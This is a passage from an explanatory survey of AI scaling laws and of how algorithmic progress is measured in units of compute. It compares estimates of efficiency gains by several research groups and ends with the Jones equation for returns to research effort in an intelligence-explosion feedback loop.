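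The last row does not mean that a model with ten times the compute is three million times as capable. Cunningham and colleagues use this scale because the choice of scale cancels out when they calculate the strength of the whole feedback loop. If the points are half the size, each one adds half as much to research. The loop's strength depends on how much extra research a given amount of compute leads to, and the ECI covers only the first step, from compute to capability.

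Models with the same overall score can also have different strengths. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark, but worse on one that involved images. Coding is probably more useful for AI research than working with images, so two models with the same ECI could differ a lot in how much they help to build their successors.

### Practice and thinking time

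The scaling laws for language describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Jones's experiments found a clear scaling law for reinforcement learning, but they used a board game, which has simple rules and an unambiguous winner. For language models, Cunningham and colleagues report that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished. There is little public information about how much compute developers have used for any kind of training since 2024.

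The ECI offers indirect evidence. Ho and colleagues found that capability at the frontier rose by 0.35 units a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. They link the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. But the estimated change came several months before the first of these models, and the same kind of test detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none. The timing fits a real change reasonably well, but it doesn't show how much of that change came from reinforcement learning.

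Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. In the running-total experiment of Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four steps at once without writing out its reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Reasoning also stopped models from repeating their earlier mistakes, which making them larger had not done. Asking a model several times and combining its answers did not give the same benefit as using a larger model.

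Compute used in training and compute used to produce an answer can partly replace each other. On the 9×9 Hex board, Jones found that a program with ten times more training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the compute per move. He had expected adding compute during play to be a much more efficient way to improve. He thought compute during play could replace training because the program then has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position.

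*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) measured the return on running time for AI agents in ten categories of long task. In its model, the odds of success rise as a power of the time spent. If the power is 1 and an agent starts with a score of 50 per cent, each doubling of time doubles the odds, and the score rises to 67, 80, 89 and then 94 per cent. The gains shrink as the score approaches 100 per cent, even though the odds keep doubling. This S-shaped curve predicted scores better than a straight line in eight of the ten categories. The power varied with the model and the type of task, so forecasters can't apply a single return on running time to AI research.

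An AI that reinvests its abilities can use more computing power for training or for thinking time. Developers pay for training once and every copy of the model benefits, but they pay for thinking time again with each new problem. However, an AI that rents more machines can use them to think immediately, without waiting months for a new model.

### Running out of data

Each tenfold increase in compute in the table of losses needs about three times as much text, and compute alone cannot make up for a shortage. Suppose developers could get only 5.3 trillion tokens, the best amount for 10²⁵ operations. By the corrected formula, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.86. With enough data, they could reach the same loss with about 56 times 10²⁵ operations.

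How soon a shortage of data matters depends on whether developers can use existing data better or produce more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier study's argument that most algorithmic progress works like an increase in data, so a shortage need not stop improvement. They also cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress has come from better data. Filtering bad text out of a dataset may help only once, but practice problems for reinforcement learning could be easier to keep producing, and AI systems may be able to design them. Data would then be another product of cognitive reinvestment, though generating problems this way works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming.

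### From test scores to research

The curve that matters for an intelligence explosion relates compute to the ability to do AI research, and no scaling law has measured it. Existing scaling laws cover what was easy to measure on hundreds of models: predicting text, winning games and answering questions with known answers. Research also involves choosing which questions to work on, and the results of a bad choice may take months to appear.

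Research ability might follow the same smooth curve as other skills. It might also depend on long chains of correct steps, in which case small improvements would suddenly make much longer projects possible. Or compute might bring much faster improvement in the parts of research that a computer can check than in the rest. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy, and they think the narrow ones could accelerate alone. They consider the relationship between compute and the ECI the best-measured part of their feedback loop, but they have almost no evidence of how much one more point of ECI adds to research.

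## How is algorithmic progress in AI measured in units of computing power?

Scaling laws describe how extra compute affects performance when the algorithms stay the same. To measure improvements in algorithms, researchers compare how much compute an older and a newer method need to reach the same performance. If the older method needs ten times as much, the newer one has a compute-equivalent gain of 10, because switching to it helps as much as having ten times the compute. Hippke compared chess programs this way and found that the 2021 version of Stockfish had a gain of 32 over the 2013 version.

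Machine learning researchers usually report accuracy, translation scores or playing strength, which are hard to compare. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that going from 94.99 to 99.99 per cent accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89 to 94. Measuring progress in compute avoids some of these problems. A tenfold saving in compute means the same in every field, and it multiplies with any improvement in hardware. However, it doesn't measure how useful the chosen level of performance is.

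### Matching AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, took AlexNet as their standard. This was the network with which Geoffrey Hinton's team won the 2012 image-recognition contest. For 79.1 per cent of test pictures, the right label was among its first five guesses. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks on the same 1.28 million pictures, mostly from public code, and noted when each one drew level. They then multiplied the operations per picture by the number of pictures and the number of passes through them. OpenAI lists the networks that set a new record for efficiency:

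| Network | Date | Passes through the pictures | Training compute (teraflop/s-days) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 3.1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 0.71 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.28 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.15 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.12 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.069 | 44 |

One teraflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at a trillion operations a second. EfficientNet needed far fewer passes through the training data than AlexNet and about half as many operations per picture. GoogLeNet used more than twice as many operations per picture as AlexNet, but it learned quickly enough to need less compute overall.

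A 44-fold fall is about five and a half halvings. The dates in the table imply one halving every 15 months, while Hernandez and Brown give a figure of 16 months. If hardware had followed Moore's law and doubled in efficiency every two years, it would have improved 11-fold over the same seven years.

The exact figure depends on small choices. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Networks are also trained in steps that shrink during training, and at first many of them reached AlexNet's level just when the steps became smaller. Hernandez and Brown made the steps shrink gradually instead, which barely changed the networks' final accuracy but often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

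Other tasks seemed to show faster progress. In 2017, the transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. About a year after its predecessor, DeepMind's AlphaZero matched its performance at Go with 8 times less compute. Each figure is based on only two systems, and the Go figure comes from a single research group.

Hernandez and Brown also estimated the growth in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The largest training runs used 300,000 times as much compute in 2018 as in 2012, and by 2018 algorithms had become 25 times as efficient at reaching AlexNet's level. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase. Hernandez and Brown called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work, since it applies a rate from one image-recognition task to the whole frontier of AI.

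They thought the method underestimates progress, because it starts measuring only once a system has reached the chosen level. It leaves out AlexNet's own advance over earlier systems, which might have needed an enormous amount of compute to match it. They also guessed that a scaled-up version of an early Atari-playing program could have needed 1,000 or more times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go equally well. On the other hand, the method counts only the final training run. EfficientNet's design came partly from an automated search through possible networks, and the table leaves out the compute used for that search.

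### From a threshold to a fitted curve

The choice of threshold can matter even more. An old method can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so newer algorithms save only a modest amount, but it might never reach a very hard target, which makes the saving almost unlimited. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the halving time for the required compute ranged from 7.7 months for a target of 60 per cent accuracy to 0.67 months for 88 per cent. They therefore fitted one curve to the results of many networks at different levels of accuracy.

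Erdil and Besiroglu worked at Epoch AI, then a new research organisation, which Besiroglu had co-founded with six others. Epoch AI's *announcing epoch* describes its purpose as studying trends in machine learning and forecasting AI that could affect society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to its *2022 impact report*, Epoch AI began in April 2022 and received $1.96 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

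Erdil and Besiroglu's dataset covered 124 image classifiers tested on ImageNet, the collection of pictures that Hernandez and Brown had used. Few of the original papers reported the compute used, so they estimated it from each network's design and training. They included at most three networks from each paper and used the original researchers' published results, leaving out later re-implementations.

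Their model predicts how often a network's first guess is correct:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI. C stands for effective compute and D for effective data. Multiplying the two terms means that a network short of data can gain only so much from extra compute. With the fitted values, they are:

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(pictures)

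Compute and the number of pictures are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The model then predicts an accuracy of 61 per cent, close to the actual accuracy of about 63 per cent.

The rate of progress comes from comparing two ways to raise C. A year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159 to C. To add the same amount with more compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given C halves about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation on 100 resampled versions of their data and got an average halving time of 8.95 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.40.

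This is nearly twice as fast as the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown estimated. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the difference partly to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target. That can't be the main reason, because they estimate only 7.7 months even for a target of 60 per cent accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's. The two studies also used different networks and estimated compute differently.

To divide the credit for higher accuracy, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory. An old network can be turned into a new one by changing its date, its compute and its data one at a time. The accuracy each change adds depends on the order, so the method averages over all six orders. Between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, a network from a few years later, it attributes 71 per cent of the improvement to better algorithms and 29 per cent to compute. Between ResNeXt-101 and the later BiT-L, it attributes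 25 per cent to algorithms, 50 per cent to compute and 25 per cent to data. Over the whole period, algorithms and compute contributed roughly equally, similar to what Grace had found in her domains. "Compute" here includes growth in spending as well as better hardware.

### Language models

The most influential estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of Epoch AI and MIT. The team included Neil Thompson, who had worked on the textbook survey of algorithms. They collected data on more than 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests, and had enough information to use 231, published between 2012 and 2023. They compared the models on two collections of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, and an older collection of English text, Penn Treebank. Researchers had been testing models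 on these for years, so old and new systems had comparable scores. The study covers only pretraining, not later improvements such as fine-tuning and better prompts.

Ho and colleagues started from the scaling law for Chinchilla, which predicts loss (L) from parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and added the publication date:

L = A/(N × e^(at))^α + B/(D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a chosen starting date. A model from a later year behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it does, and a and b measure how quickly this advantage grows. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. The main version omits the loss that even a perfect model would have, because Ho and colleagues could not estimate it reliably. Including it barely changed the result.

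The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, so effective compute doubled at the same rate.

They compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score from the others. The version they chose was simpler than the most accurate one and predicted almost exactly as well. Combining the ten best versions gave a similar halving time of 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Versions that assumed no algorithmic progress predicted the missing scores noticeably worse, so the data support the existence of progress more firmly than any particular rate.

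Ho and colleagues also looked for later models that matched three well-known ones. The halving times were 5.9 months for GPT-2, 6.9 for Gopher and 14.9 for Megatron-LM. This check avoids the formula's assumptions, but its result depends heavily on which model is the target, as with the image classifiers.

### What a halving time implies

If compute requirements halve every T months, algorithms become 2^(12/T) times as efficient in a year. When T is 8.4 months, that is 2^1.43, or about 2.7. Five years contain 60/8.4 = 7.14 halvings, which gives a compute-equivalent gain of 2^7.14, or about 140. A model trained with 10²² operations should therefore perform as well as one trained with 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations and methods five years older.

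| Estimate | Halving time | Gain in one year | Gain in five years | Five-year gain across the 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 16 months | 1.7 | 13 | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 8.95 months | 2.5 | 100 | 5 to 120,000 |
| Ho and colleagues, language | 8.4 months | 2.7 | 140 | 18 to 10,000 |
| Moore's law, for comparison | 24 months | 1.4 | 6 | – |

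An interval that looks tolerable in months becomes enormous after a few years of compounding. This affects the best-known number from the study of language models, a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues based it on the slightly faster rate from their ten best versions. Nine years at 8.4 months per halving would give a gain of about 7,400-fold, and the ends of the interval would give 190-fold and 17-million-fold. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation, and they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

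Over the same period, physical compute grew about a million-fold, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Counted in doublings, algorithms supplied about 42 per cent of that growth. Measured by Shapley values, algorithms account for 5 to 40 per cent of the improvement in performance, depending on the pair of models compared, and larger models and more data account for the rest. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, for example, their share is 19 per cent.

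Algorithmic improvements accounted for a smaller share of the gains in comparisons between more recent models. Research may not have slowed, though, because spending on compute had grown so fast. Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of algorithmic progress changed at the start of a given year. They estimated faster progress afterwards for every year they tried from 2016 to 2020, but the difference was large only for 2017, and they did not consider this strong evidence of an acceleration. Their formula assumes steady progress within each period, so it can't be used to determine whether improvements came smoothly or in jumps.

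### The transformer's contribution

Ho and colleagues separately estimated the effect of the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. They allowed the 103 transformers in their data to have a lower loss than the other models, most of which were older recurrent networks that read text one word at a time. The transformer lowered the loss by only 4.6 per cent, but loss falls so slowly with scale that the older designs would have needed about 7.2 times as much compute (interval 3.3 to 45.7) to match it.

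A gain of 7.2 equals about two years of progress at the average rate, or about 20 per cent of the total since 2014, counted in doublings. This is a lot for one idea, but most of the measured progress came from other improvements. Hernandez and Brown's figure of 61 for translation is much higher partly because it includes everything else that researchers learned between 2014 and 2017. The transformer may also have helped in a way that neither figure includes, by making it practical to use much more compute on one model.

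### Does better software save compute or data?

Algorithmic progress is compute-augmenting if it works like an increase in compute, and data-augmenting if it works like an increase in data. Compute-augmenting progress is less useful to a developer who is running out of text to train on, so the distinction matters for an AI that tries to improve itself.

Erdil and Besiroglu found that compute-augmenting progress explained 4 to 11 times as much of the improvement in image classifiers as data-augmenting progress did. They could not statistically distinguish the gain in effective data from zero. For language models, data-augmenting progress seems to have mattered more. The fitted values of Ho and colleagues imply that effective data grew about 2.5-fold a year, while effective model size grew by only about 6 per cent.

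Part of this contrast comes from how the two studies define their terms. EfficientNet matched AlexNet with 4 passes through the same pictures instead of 90. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, this would count as a saving in compute, since the number of different pictures did not change. Language models are usually trained on most of their text only once, so a method that achieves the same performance with half the text also needs about half the compute. Data-augmenting progress in language therefore also saves compute.

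Cunningham and colleagues cite this result on running out of data, but it is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues could not reliably distinguish either of the two growth rates from zero. When the estimate for model size rose, the one for data fell, and only their sum was reasonably stable. They also could not tell whether algorithms had become more efficient at using text or researchers had chosen better text.

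### Progress that is hard to separate

The most serious difficulty is that algorithms and compute improved together. If every new model were both larger and better designed than the last, a formula that attributed all the improvement to size would fit the data as well as one that attributed it all to design. The real data are more varied, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the two contributions are still hard to separate. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the economist Parker Whitfill later argued that correcting for this problem might reduce the estimated gain about tenfold.

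The results also depend on how researchers count data. Ho and colleagues used the size of the training text. When they instead counted every token a model was trained on, including repeats, the halving time fell to 3.5 months. With the same count, it was 9.1 months if they assumed that models with no reported number of passes were trained on their data only once. They regard these results as broadly consistent because the intervals overlap, although a halving time of 3.5 months would mean an 11-fold gain each year rather than 2.7-fold.

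Changes in testing can also look like better algorithms. Early language models often trained only on the benchmark's own training text, while later ones trained on large collections of text from the internet. In one experiment, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a model's training data cut its perplexity (e^L, where lower is better) on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress cuts perplexity by about 10 per cent, so the added text had the same effect as nearly four years of progress. They expected such changes to affect only a few models and to act mostly as noise.

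None of these methods shows which innovations mattered most. Hernandez and Brown tried to find out how much batch normalisation, a technique for keeping signals inside a network at a manageable size, had contributed to ShuffleNet. When they removed it, the network did not learn at all. But the designers had built ShuffleNet around the technique, so we can't conclude that it was responsible for all of the progress.

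Some of the progress may be adaptation to bigger computers, as with Christiano's chess programs. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment, close to the one AI Impacts had rated most highly, in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy modernised a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. He cut its error rate by 60 per cent without extra compute or data, but a miniature transformer with the same compute performed poorly. Ho and colleagues likewise warn that their results do not show that a tiny model trained with every modern technique could match a huge one.

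### Descent from the 2013 programme

These three studies are only indirectly connected to Yudkowsky's programme, and none of them cites *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Hernandez and Brown discuss Grace's report at length, extend her figures for mixed integer programming, and thank her for her help. Erdil and Besiroglu cite both Grace and Christiano's post about chess. Ho and colleagues cite neither, although they thank Carl Shulman, whose remark about Intel's staff appears in Yudkowsky's paper. Like Grace, all three teams measured progress but not the research effort behind it.

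Their estimates describe past progress, with data ending in 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses their 8.4-month halving time as an input. But when Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to individual innovations, they could account for only about 3,360-fold, most of it from improvements whose value grows with scale.

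## Where do the efficiency gains come from, and do they depend on scale?

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain by replacing the modern components of a small transformer (3.6 million parameters) with older ones, one at a time. After each swap, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Neil Thompson worked on both this study and the one that produced the 22,000-fold figure.

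| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Adjusting parameters with the AdamW method instead of ordinary gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal codes for the positions of words | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, the function that each artificial neuron applies | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for shrinking the training steps | Less than 1.05 |

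The gains from individual components don't multiply. Multiplying the individual results for four components implied that putting the old versions back together would make the model need 3.55 times as much compute, but when the team tried it, the model needed only 1.33 times as much. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T. Tests of single components therefore exaggerate what each one contributed. The 1.33 is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7.

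At this small scale, the team also found the modern transformer to be 7.9 times as efficient as the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language models before the transformer. Other researchers' results suggest a further factor of about 2 from mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each token. Better datasets might contribute a factor of 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens a factor of 1.6. Together, these gains multiply to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

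### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing factor by training models of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They assumed that even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.9. The loss above 1.9 fell as compute to the power −0.093 for the modern transformer, −0.089 for a transformer without the later refinements, and −0.067 for the LSTM. The refinements therefore help about equally at every scale, while the advantage of transformers over LSTMs roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

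The other gain that grows with scale came from balancing model size and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, instead of favouring size, as Kaplan and colleagues had advised in 2020. Following the 2020 advice wasted little compute at the scale of the experiments behind it, but more as training runs grew.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold for a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023. This is the product of a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers, a 3.7-fold gain from better balancing model size and data, and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else they counted. The first two gains depend on scale, and together they account for 88 per cent of the total when it is measured in doublings. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in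 ten years. Developers with large budgets have therefore gained far more from the same ideas than those with small ones.

The figure of 352 is extrapolated from experiments that took three days on eight graphics cards, and the largest runs used tens of thousands of times less compute than the 2023 budget. If the difference between the two exponents is 25 per cent smaller, the total gain falls to 485; if it is 25 per cent larger, the gain rises to 35,860. That range includes 22,000, so the remaining 6.5-fold gap may not need an explanation. Few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, and better settings might make them look more efficient.

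The 3.7 figure is also doubtful. Gundlach and colleagues calculated it with DeepMind's original constants, which Epoch AI later corrected, and the corrected constants give about 2.4. The calculation also assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice, and nobody knows how many did. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on the MIT study, says the change of balance corrected a single mistake. If so, the change is a poor guide to future progress, because developers can correct that mistake only once.

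### How much is better data?

All these experiments used the same collection of web text, so they could not detect any gain from better data. Most estimates of algorithmic progress include that gain, because they can't separate better text from better algorithms. Beren Millidge's argument that most of the progress comes from better data is therefore compatible with every published estimate of total progress. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author made a similar argument in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

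Gundlach and colleagues counter with a large 2024 comparison of training datasets. Its best new dataset reduced the compute needed by a factor of 10, but most of the older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another. Counted in doublings, even a factor of 10 is less than a quarter of a 22,000-fold gain. If the estimate for transformers is right, the remaining 6.5 must also be split among data, tokenisers and any innovations the team missed.

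This reply is stronger for the years up to 2023 than for those since. The 2024 dataset was a large improvement on its predecessors, and later ones may be even better. Gundlach and colleagues also mention evidence that discarding the right examples can make error fall exponentially as the dataset grows, rather than as a power law. If so, gains from data would also depend on scale, and a comparison at one size would understate them.

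### The choice of baseline

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old algorithm researchers use as the baseline. On the MIT figures, an LSTM would need about 77 times the compute to match a modern transformer at 2017 budgets, and about 1,700 times at 2023 budgets. The transformer's design is the same in both cases, so its advantage grew by about two-thirds a year only because developers could afford larger training runs.

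Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained on budgets that grow 4.1-fold a year. The models' efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but it is always twice that of an ordinary transformer, so the rate of progress by that measure is zero. Both rates are correct, but the 63 per cent figure matters to a developer deciding whether to switch from LSTMs, while one who already uses transformers doesn't get that yearly gain.

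This weakens the distinction between software and hardware, which estimates of effective compute treat as able to grow independently. If efficiency rises partly because compute does, a halt in compute growth would also stop some of the apparent software progress. In their forecasts of time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues assume that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. They note that their model rules out a software intelligence explosion, so the forecasts cannot serve as evidence against one.

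How much the link inflates an estimate depends on the age of the baseline. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so it reports a 3.3-fold gain. Suppose the company instead applied its 2026 methods to the 2025 budget, and the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the resulting model. The gain with compute held fixed would then be 2.5-fold.

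The correction is modest when the baseline is only a year old, but when it is an LSTM from 2012, more than a decade of growth in compute inflates the result. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare each model with a recent one, so he expects scale dependence to have little effect on their internal estimates. He also asks them to publish both calculations, since nobody outside the companies can check his guess. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale dependence as only weak evidence that past progress is a bad guide to the future.

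### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the annual gain now range from about 2-fold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study of language models measured text prediction after pretraining and found a gain of nearly 3-fold a year. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, guesses that progress on useful tasks such as software engineering was about 4.5-fold a year over the previous two years. It guesses somewhat less than 3-fold for prediction alone, because developers had shifted their attention to reinforcement learning and to data that improves task performance more than it lowers loss.

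*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about six-fold a year. Ho and colleagues combined their capability scale with data on the training compute of frontier models, then separated the gains due to compute from those due to software. They call their estimate higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

A rough calculation from other figures in the study suggests why it is higher. Ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, so 4.1-fold annual growth in compute would add about 0.24 units a year. The frontier rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024, which leaves 0.11 for software, equivalent to a 1.9-fold annual gain in efficiency. After that it rose by 0.69 units a year, which leaves 0.45, or a 14-fold gain. This calculation is too crude to replace the study's own estimate, but it shows that the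 answer depends heavily on the period.

Reasoning models may explain part of the acceleration. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to a reasoning model brings the same benefit as about ten times more pretraining compute. But estimates based on training compute leave out the extra compute that these models use for each answer, so some of the apparent saving is compute that has moved from training to use.

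The highest estimate is for efficiency gains in matching the capabilities of earlier models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at successive models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with less training compute than any earlier model. On this measure, the compute required fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, including gains made after pretraining.

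A LessWrong reader objected that the result in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* came mainly from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any competent successor would look like a great advance. The reply was that required compute still fell 16- to 26-fold a year at capability levels that included neither model. The objection therefore weakens the top of the range more than the bottom.

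| Estimate | What improved | Years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, reconstructed from known innovations | 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training time to reach GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | 2.5 |
| The 2024 study of language models | Loss on standard texts | 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
| Redwood Research | Useful tasks (a guess) | 2023–2025 | 4.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability across many benchmarks | To 2025 | 6 |
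| MIRI | Compute to match an earlier model | 2023–2025 | 16–60 |

The second row comes from a 700-fold fall in training time over seven years. Cunningham and colleagues attribute all of it to algorithms, although faster machines also reduce training time. If most of the fall is due to algorithms, progress at a modest, fixed level of performance has been faster than the MIT experiments suggest. Davidson also mentions rumours that AI companies see 10-fold gains each year, which he thinks they probably calculate by comparing each new model with the previous year's methods.

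### Anthropic's figures

Outsiders usually have to guess how much compute a company used to train a model. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates for Anthropic's models have typically been too high. He said that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

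An earlier sign of the problem came in March 2025, when Willison (2025) published a correction from Anthropic saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. After Kaplan's statement, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reported a clarification that the new figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations on some 50,000 chips. In reply to the clarification, he halved his estimate of the number of chips. He also pointed out that the word "most" allows for the very largest models to have used more operations.

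The effect on estimates of algorithmic progress depends on how the errors changed over time. If outsiders always overestimated compute fourfold, the errors would cancel out, because the rate depends only on the ratio between one model's compute and another's. But if they were right about a 2023 model and overestimated its 2025 successor's compute fourfold, they would credit compute with a fourfold gain that came from software. Over two years, that would make a 12-fold annual gain look like a 6-fold one.

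The second case is plausible, because companies have disclosed less about their compute in recent years. The Rosetta Stone and catch-up estimates both rely on outsiders' estimates of compute, so the true rates could be higher. But if outsiders overestimated compute by more for earlier models than for later ones, the true rates would be lower. Settling this would require the compute used for each model, not just an upper limit for "most" of them.

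Kaplan's post also includes data on pretraining loss, which help explain why estimates based on loss differ from those based on capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. An estimate based on loss would show almost no progress between the three Sonnet models and would wrongly rank GPT-4.5 above o3.

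More recently, the disagreement between loss and capability measures has reversed. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Measured capability has not accelerated to match, and researchers do not agree on why. A loss-based estimate for 2026 might therefore show much faster software progress than one based on capability.

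Kaplan's account also limits how far the MIT result applies to recent models. If compute for each model has grown more slowly than outsiders thought, larger training runs can explain less of the recent gain in efficiency. The MIT experiments cover only pretraining methods up to 2023 and leave out the reinforcement learning that distinguished the three Sonnet models. Nobody has published comparable experiments on whether those newer methods also work better at larger scales.

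## Does AI research give rising or falling returns to effort?

Estimates of algorithmic progress leave out how much research the progress took. Some researchers have tried to account for this by estimating r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Of modern measures, r is the closest to what Yudkowsky wanted to measure, although it came from growth economics, not his paper.

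### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones published the underlying equation in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

When researchers apply it to AI, the symbols have these meanings:

- A is the efficiency of the software, so the left-hand side is its proportional growth rate.
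- I is the research input, such as the number of researchers at work.
- λ is the return on adding researchers at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is lower if they duplicate one another's work.
- β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.
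- θ is a constant that depends on the units.

The return to research effort, r, is λ/β. Suppose that efficiency, A, and research input, I, grow at steady rates, g_A and g_I. Efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if A^(−β) × I^λ stays the same over time, so the growth of I^λ, at rate λg_I, must cancel the decline of A^(−β), at rate βg_A. This gives λg_I = βg_A, so r can be measured as g_A/g_I. If research input doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, r is 2.

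Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so I = kA for some constant k, and the growth rate of A becomes θk^λ × A^(λ−β). Every improvement raises the growth rate if r is above 1, because λ is then larger than β, and lowers it if r is below 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In the runaway version of Moore's law, λ is 1, and the boundary, where each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, is r = 1.

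Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example on each side of that boundary. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as much research as the last, r is about 0.6 and progress fades. If it takes one and a half times as much, r is about 1.7 and progress keeps accelerating.

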